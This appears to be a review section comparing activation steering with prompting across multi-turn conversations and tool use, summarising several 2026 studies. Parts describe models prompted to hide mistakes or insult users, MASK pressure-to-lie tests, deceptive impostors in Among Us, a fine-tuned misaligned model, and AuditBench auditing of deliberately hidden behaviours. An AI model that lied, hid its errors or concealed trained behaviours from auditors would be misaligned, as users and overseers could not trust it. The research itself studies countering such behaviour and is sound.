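An instruction at the start of a conversation appears only once, while the text after it keeps growing. Steering is applied again at every new token, so the hundredth reply receives as much of it as the first. Its effect should therefore last longer than a prompt's. In experiments it sometimes does, but the replies can also become repetitive, or the behaviour can fade even though the steering continues.

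### An instruction given only once

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, measured how a prompt's effect fades over a conversation. At the first turn, they told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B to answer as a person who strongly values, or strongly rejects, the welfare of people close to them (a value psychologists call benevolence). The models then answered 100 questions about values with no reminder. The researchers shuffled the questions and ran each kind of conversation 50 times.

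A judge model scored each answer by ranking it among texts with known positions on a scale from −10 to 10. Kim and colleagues preferred ranking to direct rating because changing the judge switched direct ratings between support and opposition 48% of the time, compared with 29% for ranking.

Scores for both instructions drifted gradually towards neutral over the 100 turns, slightly faster for the instruction to reject benevolence. This experiment tested only one value in two models, but the effects of prompts also faded in most of the other experiments described below.

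A likely reason is that the instruction becomes a tiny part of what the model reads. Kim and colleagues' instruction is about 23 words long. If each answer is 100 words, the instruction makes up about 0.2% of the text by the end of the conversation. Attention isn't simply proportional to length, but the model has far more other text to attend to than it did at the start.

Steering isn't necessarily a better choice, because its effect may be too weak to begin with. Kim and colleagues also tried to shift Qwen3 32B's values with steering vectors, at strengths from −10 to +10, and got only limited control even in single answers.

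### Twenty turns at a fixed strength

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compares steering with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's first message. The researchers held six 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B for each of five AxBench concepts, such as islands or the textures of materials. The instruction was to incorporate the concept "throughout your responses". For each steering method, the researchers kept the settings that had scored best on the first turn.

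The table shows the share of replies that passed on each measure, averaged separately over the first three turns and the last three. Linear-AcT shifts and rescales activations at several layers. The principal-component method comes from Zou and colleagues.

| Method | On concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Covariance method | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
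| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Principal component | 30% → 34% | 39% → 6% | 15% → 2% |

The prompted replies stayed fluent but lost the concept, while the CAA replies kept the concept but became unreadable.

The researchers attribute CAA's collapse to repetition loops. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model tends to become more likely to produce it again. The phrase stays in the context at the next turn, while steering keeps pushing the model towards similar words. The program also always picked the most probable token, with no penalty for repetition, which makes a loop harder to escape. The collapse might have been milder with random sampling.

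A small risk of breakdown per turn can produce these figures. The first three turns and the last three are centred 17 turns apart, and over that distance CAA's fluent share fell to a fifth of its starting value. If a conversation never recovers once it has broken down, that fall corresponds to a risk of roughly 9% per turn (0.91¹⁷ ≈ 0.20). For the covariance method, the risk is about 1% per turn (0.99¹⁷ ≈ 0.84).

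The covariance method is meant to remove everything from the vector except the target concept. An average difference can also include a topic, writing style or typical length that the examples with the concept happened to share. The program would then push the output towards those features too, at every token.

To build the vector, the researchers collect activations for many concepts. They average the activations for each concept c to get μ_c, then average those averages to get a common centre μ_G. The target concept t has the offset

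δ = μ_t − μ_G

They then measure how far each concept's activations spread from the centre in every direction, using the matrix

S_c = average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ

For a direction w of length 1, the number wᵀS_c w is the average squared distance from the centre along w. A useful direction has a large spread for the target and a small spread for the other concepts, so the researchers look for directions in which

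A = S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other concepts)

is largest. The number r sets how heavily to penalise spread that other concepts share. The best k directions are the leading eigenvectors of A, and the steering vector is the part of δ that lies within them:

v = WWᵀδ

where the columns of W are those k directions. The calculation needs no training.

The researchers checked the filter by taking about 90% of their examples from one topic. Without the filter, the vector pointed mostly towards the topic (cosine similarity 0.85) and its AxBench score fell by 46%. With the filter, the similarity was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%.

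A cleaner vector may well cause fewer loops, but the 20-turn test doesn't isolate that cause. In the first three turns, 35% of CAA's replies already failed on fluency, so the steering strength was probably too high from the start. A weaker setting might have produced the concept less often and lasted longer.

The covariance method's lead over the system prompt at the end is also uncertain. The difference between 80% and 71% is about eight replies out of 90, with three from each conversation.

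These results give some support to the screening view. The researchers tested seven methods, including the prompt and two steering methods that rarely produced the concept. The methods' ranking was the same at the end as at the start, except that two near the bottom swapped places. A developer could have used the first turn to pick the best method, but not to predict how many of CAA's replies would be usable by turn 20.

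### An effect that fades under constant steering

*DIAL* (2026) describes an intervention that acts at every token and still weakens. DIAL is a small trained network attached to one layer of a model whose weights stay fixed. It takes an instruction and the most recent activations as input and computes a separate edit for each token. The instruction doesn't need to be in the user's prompt.

The training target combines the model's predictions with and without the instruction:

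p_α(token) ∝ p_without(token)^(1−α) · p_with(token)^α

At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and at α = 2 it exaggerates the instruction's effect. The network learns to edit activations so that the model's predictions match this target for any α between 0.5 and 2.

To test DIAL in conversation, the researchers gave Gemma 2 9B ten AxBench requests in a row for each concept, none of which were in DIAL's training data. The prompted model was given the concept only in the user's first message, while DIAL steered every token at α = 2. Two judge models rated the concept's presence from 0 to 2.

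| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| Prompt in the first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

Without steering, the score at turn 10 was 0.16, so the prompt had almost no effect left. DIAL did much better but lost more than half of its own effect.

DIAL was trained only on single replies, and activations late in a conversation probably differ from those in its training data. The researchers trained another version with one to four unrelated earlier turns placed before half of the requests. Its overall score, which also counts relevance and fluency, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original version's score had dropped to 0.75 by turn 10. The longer training took 12 hours of GPU time instead of about four.

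This is good evidence for the application view, because the language model and the type of edit stayed the same. But it doesn't prove that the original edits were sound, since the network learned new ones.

Repeating the prompt in every user message was also a much simpler remedy. It raised the overall score for prompting alone at turn 10 from 0.25 to 1.34, about as good as DIAL with the longer training. Combining the repeated prompt with the original DIAL raised the score to 1.47. A developer who controls the messages should therefore compare steering with a repeated prompt, since a prompt given only once fades and is easy to beat.

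### Thirty turns in an occupational role

In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) tested whether a model would stay in an assigned occupational role, and found no clear advantage for steering. They used six roles, including a mergers-and-acquisitions lawyer and a cashier. For each question, they subtracted the activations under the model's default prompt from those under a prompt assigning the role, then averaged the differences to get a steering vector.

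The experiment used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in 30-turn conversations, with 18 conversations for each condition. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 3 for how well it fitted the role. The table compares the average rating for the first five turns with the average for the last five.

| Condition | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 2.37 → 2.19 | 2.44 → 2.11 |
| Vector alone | 2.42 → 2.32 | 2.16 → 2.03 |
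| Prompt and vector | 2.62 → 2.21 | 2.44 → 2.24 |

On Qwen, the rating fell more slowly with the vector alone than with the prompt, by 0.0037 points per turn (95% interval −0.0013 to 0.0087), or about 0.11 points from the first turn to the last (−0.04 to 0.25). Eighteen conversations are too few to tell whether the vector's effect held up modestly better than the prompt's or no better.

Combining the prompt with the vector gave Qwen the highest initial rating, but the rating then fell faster than with the prompt alone and ended at about the same level. A developer who tested only the opening turns would have expected the benefit to last.

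Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did find one late advantage on Qwen. In the last five turns, the share of replies that were both coherent and fully in role was 13.3 percentage points higher with the vector alone. They chose those turns after seeing their first results, so they treat the advantage as suggestive.

On Llama, the vector alone hardly worked. At the first turn, 11% of steered replies were fully in role, compared with 44% of prompted ones. The steered rating then fell more slowly than the prompted one, probably because it started lower.

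The study also bears on whether steering builds up in the key-value cache. In an extra condition, the model wrote later replies with access to the keys and values it had computed while the program was steering earlier ones. The role faded at about the same rate as in the main steered condition, in both models. This agrees with Vitenko's finding that steering at paragraph breaks barely spread through the cache, though this study could also have missed a small effect.

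A role can fade under constant steering if the unsteered model drifts. In their Assistant Axis work, cited by Sampedro Mazon and colleagues, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that training holds chat models only loosely near a default assistant persona, and that models drift away from it. Adding the same vector everywhere shifts each activation by the same amount wherever it starts, so if the unsteered model moves away from the lawyer role over 30 turns, the steered model will tend to do so too. To prevent that, the program would have to check where each activation is before deciding how far to shift it.

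### Steering only some of the tokens

Projection-aware steering does this check. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, introduce two versions. They begin with replies that a model wrote under an honest prompt and under a dishonest one, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier provides a direction v̂ of length 1 and a boundary m. The position of an activation h along the direction is

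ρ = h · v̂

Both methods leave a token alone if ρ is at or above m. Below the boundary, the target method moves the token to a fixed point s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂, with s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest examples' positions. The mirror method moves the token by an amount that depends on how far below the boundary it was:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

Suppose m = 1, s = 4 and, for the mirror method, α = 1. The target method moves a token at −1 to 4, and the mirror method moves it to 3. The target method also moves a token at 0.8 to 4, but the mirror method moves it only to 1.2. Both methods leave a token at 2 where it is. If a developer set s equal to m, the target method would move tokens below m up to m and no further, which would limit drift.

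The settings that worked best were much stronger than the example. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues used α = 36 with the target method, which puts s 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest example. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation is calculated from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens. With the mirror method they used α = 4, which moves a token from below the boundary to seven times as far above it, not to the equal distance that "mirror" suggests.

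In their conversations, a system prompt told the model to hide its mistakes or to treat people coldly, while the program steered it towards honesty or compassion. A second, unsteered copy of the model played the user. In 20 conversations of five turns, the assistant had caused some failure, such as publishing a live access key, and the user asked about a different hidden aspect of it each time. In 40 conversations of ten turns, a distressed user looked for support.

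With Llama 3.3 70B, fixed-strength steering and both projection-aware methods restored honesty and compassion throughout the conversations, but fixed-strength steering caused the most repetition and the mirror method the least. In the compassion test, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply stayed stable with the mirror method. Under fixed-strength steering, it rose from about 4% to 18%, and replies also became less coherent. CAA had similar but much more severe problems in the 20-turn test.

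The program steered the tokens of the prompt as well as those of the reply. In tests of single replies, Llama scored 24 on a 100-point honesty scale with the dishonest prompt and 93 with an honest one. Fixed-strength steering raised the dishonest-prompt score to 75 when it covered all tokens, but only to 38 when it covered the reply alone. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from weakening the effect of the dishonest prompt as the model processes it, so developers who steer only the replies should expect a smaller improvement.

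Herbster and colleagues also measured how honesty steering affected other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama scored 82.2% without steering. The mirror method lowered the score by about 3 points, fixed-strength steering by about 13 and the target method by about 16. On Llama, ordinary exam text often falls below the honesty boundary, so the target method steered tokens that had nothing to do with lying. On Qwen3.6 27B, the same method lowered the score by less than one point.

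The researchers also tested a behaviour they hadn't used to develop the methods. A system prompt told Llama to insult people, and all three methods largely stopped it. On general requests, a judge preferred the steered model's answers to the unsteered model's only 6% of the time at the strength chosen for fixed steering. For both projection-aware methods, the figure stayed near 50%, which means little or no loss in quality. Insults and general answers were measured at different layers, so the two results don't come from exactly the same setting.

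### The honesty vector in other settings

Herbster and colleagues then applied Llama's honesty vector to tasks they hadn't used to build it. One was MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. Another was *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors lie to their crewmates during group discussions. A language model played each character, and the researchers steered only the two impostors. They also fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it behave badly on unrelated questions, and steered the fine-tuned model with the original model's vector.

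| Test | Unsteered | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Crewmate wins in *Among Us* | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Honest answers on MASK, damaged model | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers, damaged model | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

*Among Us* is the most demanding of these tests because the game lasts many turns and lying helps the impostors to win. The crewmates' success suggests that the steered impostors gave themselves away, but impostors also lose when they play badly. Herbster and colleagues rule out worse play because they found no measurable loss of ability with either method, yet in their own results the target method lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points with the same vector. The crewmates' 80% win rate with the mirror method is therefore better evidence of honesty than their 95% with the target method.

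Fixed-strength steering, which doesn't check each token's position, reached 77.1% on MASK, slightly more than the mirror method. The check therefore wasn't necessary for the effect on MASK, but the mirror method did less damage elsewhere.

Steering made only a narrow correction to the damaged model. The steered model was more honest than the original, which had scored 56.3% in that comparison, but it still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time, while the original gave none.

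A final test used AuditBench, in which an investigating agent tries to uncover a behaviour that developers have trained a model to hide. The agent succeeded 42% to 44% of the time without steering and 83% to 91% of the time when it could steer the model with either projection-aware method. With the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool, it had succeeded 35% to 39% of the time. Herbster and colleagues credit both their steering methods and their new training examples, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

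### Why the studies disagree

With the unsteered scores subtracted, the system prompt in the 20-turn test kept 78% of its initial effect, while the prompt in the DIAL test kept 3% after ten turns. The prompts' wording and position probably explain much of this difference. The system prompt called for the concept throughout the conversation, whereas the DIAL instruction came in the same message as the first request and could reasonably be read as applying to that request alone. The sharp drop at the second turn fits this explanation.

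Whether a steered concept persists also depends on the later questions. In the 20-turn test, each follow-up referred to earlier replies, which already contained the concept, so the conversation helped sustain it. The DIAL test used separate requests, and Kim and colleagues shuffled their questions. Earlier replies do less to sustain the concept when the next question is unrelated to them. This could also explain why the concept persisted under CAA but faded under DIAL, even though the program steered every reply in both cases.

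Some of the differences come from how the researchers chose the steering strength. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues required average coherence to stay above a minimum. The 20-turn test used whichever strength gave the best average score on the first turn, and a strength can have the best average even if it ruins some replies, as long as it does very well on others. This makes the later collapse of CAA less surprising, and the collapse is weak evidence of how CAA would perform at a lower strength.

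The scales also differ in which changes they detect. In the 20-turn test, a reply passed if the judge gave the concept at least 1 point out of 2, so a reply that fell from 2 to 1 would still pass. The same fall would halve the score in the DIAL test. The occupational ratings covered a narrow range near the top of a three-point scale, where a real change in a few replies barely moves the average.

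Finally, the researchers used steering for different purposes. Herbster and colleagues used it to overrule a hostile prompt, where a developer may not be able to repeat a good instruction because someone else controls the prompt. In the other studies, the prompt was cooperative, so a developer could repeat it instead of steering. Only the DIAL researchers tested that, and repeating the prompt worked better than their original steering method.

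## Does steering hold when the model uses tools?

In a conversation, a steered reply affects only the text that follows. When a model uses tools, a steered decision can also change a file, send an email or retrieve different information, and the model has to work with the result. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) uses the term "observation" for what the tool returns at each step. If steering changes the action at the third step, the observation changes too, and the fourth step starts from a different situation.

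In one RealControlBench task, a user asks an agent to copy a file in a folder and give the copy a new name, but an earlier search has turned up two files there. The agent should ask which file the user means, then enter the folder and make the copy once the user answers. An agent steered towards acting may copy the wrong file, while one steered towards asking may handle the first step well but then ask another question when it should be copying. The task succeeds only if the folder ends up with the right contents.

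### Vectors from single exchanges in 600 conversations

Cai and colleagues built their tool-use vectors from single exchanges and tested them on single decisions and whole conversations. They used 8,100 pairs of replies, 2,700 for each of the three actions (calling a tool, asking or declining). Both replies in a pair answer the same request with the same tools available, but only one takes the target action. The researchers recorded activations at the token that ends the reply.

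The single-turn test has 600 requests, 200 for each action. The follow-up score covers the 400 cases where the model should first ask or decline. A case succeeds only if the model gets that decision right and then makes a correct call after a scripted second message supplies what was missing. The multi-turn test uses 600 conversations from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use, and runs the calls in a simulated environment.

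For each model, the table gives success rates without intervention, with prompting and with two steering methods. For the principal-component methods, the brackets show whether the researchers used the activations themselves or the differences between pairs.

| Model and method | First decision | Follow-up | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unsteered | 32.00% | 13.00% | 8.33% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 40.50% | 24.50% | 9.50% |
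| Qwen3-8B, principal component (activations) | 42.00% | 16.25% | 9.50% |
| Qwen3-8B, principal component (differences) | 40.33% | 18.00% | 10.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 25.67% | 2.00% | 3.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 41.00% | 20.75% | 4.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, principal component (activations) | 29.17% | 4.00% | 5.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, linear probe | 25.83% | 1.75% | 7.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B, unsteered | 38.67% | 20.50% | 0.50% |
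| Gemma 2 9B, prompted | 65.67% | 45.25% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B, sparse autoencoder | 46.33% | 24.00% | 1.17% |
| Gemma 2 9B, principal component (differences) | 44.83% | 26.50% | 1.17% |

On Qwen, the first principal-component method beat prompting on first decisions (42.00% against 40.50%) but did clearly worse on follow-up (16.25% against 24.50%). This may be partly because the two scores cover different requests. Getting more immediate calls right raises a method's first-decision score, but those requests don't count towards follow-up.

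The vector may also interfere with the tool call, because the program keeps steering in the same direction after the second message. A vector for asking still pushes the model to ask when it has what it needs to make the call. The model can sometimes do both. In one example, unsteered Qwen called a tool with Apple's stock symbol, which the user hadn't given. With steering, it asked for the symbol, and when the user gave Tesla's, it made the call with that. Supporters of the application view would want to turn the vector off after the first reply, which would be an easy experiment.

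Gains over whole conversations were small. With the best steering method, Qwen completed 63 of the 600 conversations, compared with 57 with prompting and 50 without steering. The difference of 13 between the steered and unsteered model could easily be chance. Gemma's total rose from three to seven.

The result for Llama is clearer and counts more strongly against screening methods with single-turn tests. Steering along the weights of a linear probe raised the number of completed conversations from 18 to 42, but it had almost no effect on first decisions and slightly lowered follow-up success. A developer who screened methods with the single-turn test would have dropped the one that did best in the longer test.

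The steered score drops from about 42% on first decisions to about 10% on conversations. The unsteered score drops about as steeply, from 32.00% to 8.33%, because the two tests score different things. A conversation passes only if the tool results and the state of the environment match the reference and the model makes no call where it shouldn't. If a conversation had six independent steps, a model that got 68% of them right would pass only 10% of the time (0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10). The drop therefore doesn't show that steering weakened. To test that, researchers would have to score the same kind of decision early and late in the conversation.

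### Format rules, reasoning length and safety judgements

The other parts of RealControlBench help explain which behaviours a fixed vector can control. For each format rule, such as answering in lowercase, Cai and colleagues made a vector by subtracting the activations for a plain question from those for the same question with the instruction added. They used these vectors to steer the models on 200 new questions without the instruction. A reply counted only if it obeyed the rule, was coherent and answered the question. The table gives the best steering result for each rule, followed by the result for prompting.

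| Rule | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only lowercase letters | 89.5% / 97.5% | 82.5% / 90% | 89% / 88.5% |
| Exactly one sentence | 71% / 94% | 29% / 93% | 13% / 86% |
| No commas | 31% / 95% | 33% / 91% | 63.5% / 92.5% |
| End with a question | 15.5% / 94% | 3.5% / 89% | 6% / 89% |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0% / 97.5% | 0% / 91.5% | 0% / 93.5% |

The figures overstate how well steering works, because the researchers chose the layer and strength for each rule on the same 200 questions they used to measure it. Even so, no method produced the fixed ending. The lowercase rule applies to every word, so a constant push can enforce it. A fixed ending requires the model to do something specific at one point in the output, and a push that is the same at every token doesn't signal when to do it.

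The fixed ending also shows that a perfect probe may be of little use for finding the attention heads that control a behaviour. When the researchers chose 48 heads for ITI in Qwen, probes on 650 of the 1,152 heads perfectly separated the two kinds of example on 40 validation examples, so they were largely choosing among tied heads. Cai and colleagues suggest that the probes may have detected the wording of the added instruction, in which case the chosen heads could recognise the instruction without helping to carry it out.

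The steering vectors for reasoning length came from 64 pairs of long and short solutions to the same mathematics problems. On Qwen and Gemma, no steering method shortened the reasoning by more than 3.2%. Prompting shortened it by 41.5% on Qwen and 38.4% on Gemma, with accuracy losses of 3.6 and 4.6 percentage points. On Llama, CAA shortened the reasoning by 19.3%, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 30.6%. Prompting shortened it by 29.6% and left accuracy at 47.2%.

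Vitenko's steering at paragraph breaks did far better, but Vitenko tested it on models that often stop to doubt their work. Cai and colleagues turned off Qwen's thinking mode, which probably left less repeated checking to remove, and they used steering to raise accuracy rather than save tokens. All five steering methods raised Qwen's score on held-out problems from the source dataset, by up to 2.9 points, but none raised it on the 40 problems from a different competition, AMC 2023.

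In the safety part, a model judges a command that an agent has proposed. In one example, the user wants to know which subdirectory takes up the most space, and the agent proposes deleting it. The best steering method raised Qwen's accuracy from 37.15% to 48.26%, slightly above the 46.88% from prompting. But 187 of the 288 commands were safe, so a model that always answered "safe" would score 65%. With or without steering, Qwen labelled every command from a harmful task as unsafe, including harmless ones that only inspected files. The gain therefore came from benign tasks, and steering didn't make the model better at telling a harmless step from a harmful one within the same task.

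### Steering the decision to call a tool

A tool call also has to come at the right point, but in many models that point is easy to find. Qwen3-8B opens each call with a special marker token, so when its thinking mode is off, the first token of a reply shows whether the model is calling a tool.

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) isolated the decision to call a tool. They gave Qwen a programming task and a tool for writing files, and changed only the verb in the request. Qwen called the tool when asked to "write" the function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. They averaged the difference in activations at layer 24 and the last token of the prompt over 300 such pairs, and steered by changing only the activation at that layer and token.

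On 200 held-out pairs, adding the vector always produced a tool call and subtracting it always prevented one. These were favourable cases, because the researchers had kept only pairs in which the verb already changed the decision. But the vector also worked every time, in both directions, on requests to search the web, query a database and send an email, after they adjusted its length for each kind of request. A random vector of the same length changed no decisions on these requests.

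They then tried the vector at single decision points in conversations from τ²-Bench, a test in which an agent with many tools deals with customers. For Qwen3-8B, these contexts ran from 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, with 16 to 43 tools available. The table gives the share of decisions that each model's own vector reversed.

| Model | Calls changed to text | Text changed to calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 61.3% | 83.0% |
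| Qwen3-8B | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 95.5% | 45.0% |

Random vectors never turned a text reply into a tool call, and they removed at most 17.3% of calls. This is good evidence that a vector from short prompts can control the same decision in a long context, although the strength of the effect varies widely. The similarity between the test and the data used to make the vector doesn't explain this variation. The vector for Qwen3.5-4B came from conversations in the same τ²-Bench domain as the test, yet it had by far the weakest effect on text replies.

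In Qwen3-8B, adding the vector raised the marker's logit by an average of 19.4 in τ²-Bench, compared with 7.4 in the programming prompts. Yet it changed only 70% of decisions in τ²-Bench, compared with all of them in the programming prompts. To predict how many decisions will change, a tester needs to know both the size of the logit shift and how large a shift each decision would need to change.

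Gong and colleagues also looked at how the vector arises and found that a template in the system prompt, which shows the format of a tool call, makes calling the model's default. With the template, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for a neutral verb and 0.004 for an analysis verb such as "discuss". Without the template, it was close to zero for both. So the vector mostly suppresses or stops suppressing a behaviour that was already the default. That may be why such a simple vector works, and it is a reason to doubt that other agent decisions, such as which file to delete, will be as easy to control.

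These tests cover only the first token, so they don't show whether the model picked the right tool, gave valid arguments or finished the task. Changing a decision also doesn't necessarily improve it, since many of the text replies in τ²-Bench were presumably correct.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested how steering a model's tool use affects its answers in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*. They gave a model a few thousand questions along with a search tool, a calculator and a Python interpreter. They ranked the questions by how likely the model was to open with a tool call, then subtracted the bottom group's average activation from the top group's. Increasing the strength of this vector from −2 to +3 raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from near zero to between 79% and 100%, depending on the tool.

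When all three tools were available, steering at a strength of +2 raised the call rate from 7% to 82%, and most calls still went to a suitable tool. All calls on factual questions went to search, 99% of those on arithmetic went to the calculator, and 90% of those on string and date problems went to Python. The vector also suppressed calls to six tools not used to build it. For five of the six, it did so more strongly than a vector built for that tool alone. In all five models tested, a strength of −2 stopped calls completely, and +2 raised the call rate to 100% in four of them.

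The agent then ran real web searches on PopQA, a set of factual questions about mostly obscure subjects. Accuracy rose from 29% without searching to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. Adding a prompt that encouraged searching raised it to 58%. Gemma 4 E4B, which had the lowest accuracy without searching, improved from 18% to 44%.

The intervention improved task success, but the task favoured it. The questions came from the least popular tenth of the dataset, where searching was nearly always worthwhile, so a model that searched every time would have done well. In a separate test with questions of varying popularity, the model made the extra calls mainly for obscure subjects, which suggests that its decision to search still depends partly on whether it needs to.

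Steering too strongly damaged the tool calls. At +3, Qwen3-4B began to write malformed calls in one of the three settings, and Gemma and gpt-oss-20b sometimes named tools that didn't exist. A test that checked only for the opening marker would count all of these calls as successes.

Chen and colleagues also tried moving every activation to the same position along the vector, much as Herbster and colleagues' target method does for tokens below its boundary. This raised Gemma's call rate to 100%, but Qwen3-4B's only to 16%, far below the 82% it reached with simple addition. This is probably because a fixed position erases differences between questions that addition preserves. So projection-aware steering isn't always better for tool decisions, even though it did less damage in some conversations.

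### Fewer calls, more calls and worse answers

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, steered tool use over several steps and found that the number of calls and the quality of the answers did not rise and fall together. The models began each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code", "Search" or "AskUser". This lets a program limit steering to the marker that opens a heading, just before the model names its next action.

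For each tool, the vector is the average of

h(reasoning heading) − h(tool heading)

over worked examples that GPT-4o had written. Adding the vector pushes the model towards reasoning and away from the tool. To get the opposite effect, the researchers removed the part of the activation that lies along the vector:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

where v̂ is the vector scaled to length 1. They tested five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics problems, on questions that need current information, and on vague requests where the model should ask the user for details. The table averages the first two over the five models.

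| Condition | Maths: code calls per problem | Maths: accuracy | Current information: searches per question | Current information: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2.65 | 50.8% | 1.74 | 57.8% |
| Vector added | 0.48 | 46.4% | 1.44 | 45.8% |
| Component removed | 3.25 | 46.4% | 2.97 | 45.6% |

Steering raised and lowered the number of calls as intended, but accuracy fell by almost exactly the same amount either way. Chen and colleagues conclude that many code calls in mathematics were unnecessary, while questions about current events need searches. That fits the larger loss when steering reduced searching, but it can't explain why more searching did just as much harm. Their explanation fits Mistral Nemo even less well. With the vector added, the model searched about as often as before (1.20 times per question against 1.19), but its accuracy dropped from 59% to 47%.

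Vague requests produced the same pattern. Llama 3.1 8B normally asked 3.77 questions per task and scored 54.8 on a measure of how many missing details it recovered. Steering cut the number of questions to 1.32 and the score to 16.3. With the opposite intervention, the model asked more questions than normal (4.20), but they recovered far fewer of the missing details, for a score of 15.5.

Some of the loss may come from the prompt, because the baseline used another team's tool prompt while the steered runs needed one that required headings. In a smaller test that avoids this problem, Chen and colleagues applied the vector for code calls to Llama 3.1 8B when the model had to state its actions in JSON, a structured data format, with no headings. Steering removed 63.9% of the calls, and accuracy hardly changed (33.0% to 32.5%). The test covered only mathematics, where the model often didn't need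 the calls, so it doesn't show that steering is harmless on questions that require a search.

The JSON test also shows that the vector does more than suppress the word "Code", as does a test with renamed headings. But format still mattered. A vector built from JSON examples removed only 15.5% of calls when the model used headings. A vector both built and tested in JSON reduced tool use by making the model write malformed output. A tool-use vector can depend on how a model announces its actions, just as Gao and colleagues found that a multiple-choice vector can follow the answer letters.

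In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the activations at tool headings are almost at right angles to the vector that controls tool calls. In the smaller models, they form two loose groups at different angles to it. Chen and colleagues find this puzzling, because an activation that represents being about to use a tool should point clearly away from a vector that suppresses tool use.

Steering along v can work even when v is nearly at right angles to the model's activations. Cosine similarity, which is zero for directions at right angles, divides by the full length of the activation. In the examples used to build v, reasoning and tool activations differ along v by the length of v on average. If v is a twentieth as long as a typical activation, that difference changes the cosine similarity by only about 0.05. The effect of steering depends on how sensitive the next token is to movement along v.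 As with the answer letters, adding αv for small α changes a logit by about α g · v, where g is the logit's gradient. The angle between v and the starting activation doesn't appear in that formula.

Chen and colleagues also found that a linear probe perfectly separated the two kinds of heading in the 70-billion-parameter model (AUROC 1.000). But when they steered with the probe's direction, the model still made 1.235 tool calls per mathematics problem, compared with 0.235 when they steered with the average difference. AxBench also found that directions that were good for detection were poor for steering.

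### Is a narrow decision easier to control than a whole task?

One explanation for these results is that a vector from short examples carries over well to a narrow decision, such as whether to call a tool, but not to success on a whole task. The tool-call experiments fit this, and a simple calculation shows why good control of the decision may not help much. Suppose steering adds a call on a share s of the questions. The change in accuracy is

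s · (accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it) − damage

where the last term covers anything else that steering makes worse. On PopQA, accuracy was 29% without searches and 56% with about one per question, so a search was worth roughly 27 percentage points. If the model already knows the answer, a search is worth nothing, and perfect control of the call rate can't raise the score. If a task needs five more correct steps after the call, the tool may be worth very little until the model can do those too.

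Steering can still change the outcome of a long task when that outcome depends mainly on one behaviour. In *Among Us*, steering the impostors to be more honest changed who won, because an impostor who admits to the killing usually loses.

RealControlBench is evidence against this explanation, because its first decisions are also narrow and steering didn't control them well. The best gains were 10.0 percentage points on Qwen, 7.7 on Gemma and 3.5 on Llama. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Gong and colleagues counted any switch between text and a tool call, whereas Cai and colleagues required the right choice among three actions, a sensible reply and valid arguments.

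The studies also built their vectors from different tokens. Cai and colleagues used the token that ends a finished reply, which Hundia and colleagues found to be the weakest source for steering free text. Gong and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues in their work on call rates, used the last token of the prompt, just before the model decides. The weak first decisions may therefore be due more to how the researchers built the vectors than to tool use. Rebuilding the RealControlBench vectors from the last prompt token and rerunning the same 600 requests would test this.

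Steering experiments that change a model's decisions often rely on information a deployed system wouldn't have. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's direction can correct wrong decisions about whether to call a tool in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The experimenters steered only the cases the model had got wrong, towards a call where it had missed one and away from a call where it had made an unnecessary one. A developer doesn't know in advance which direction each request needs. Steering every request in the same direction and by the same amount is useful mainly when a model makes one kind of error much more than the other, as Qwen3-4B did when it almost never searched.

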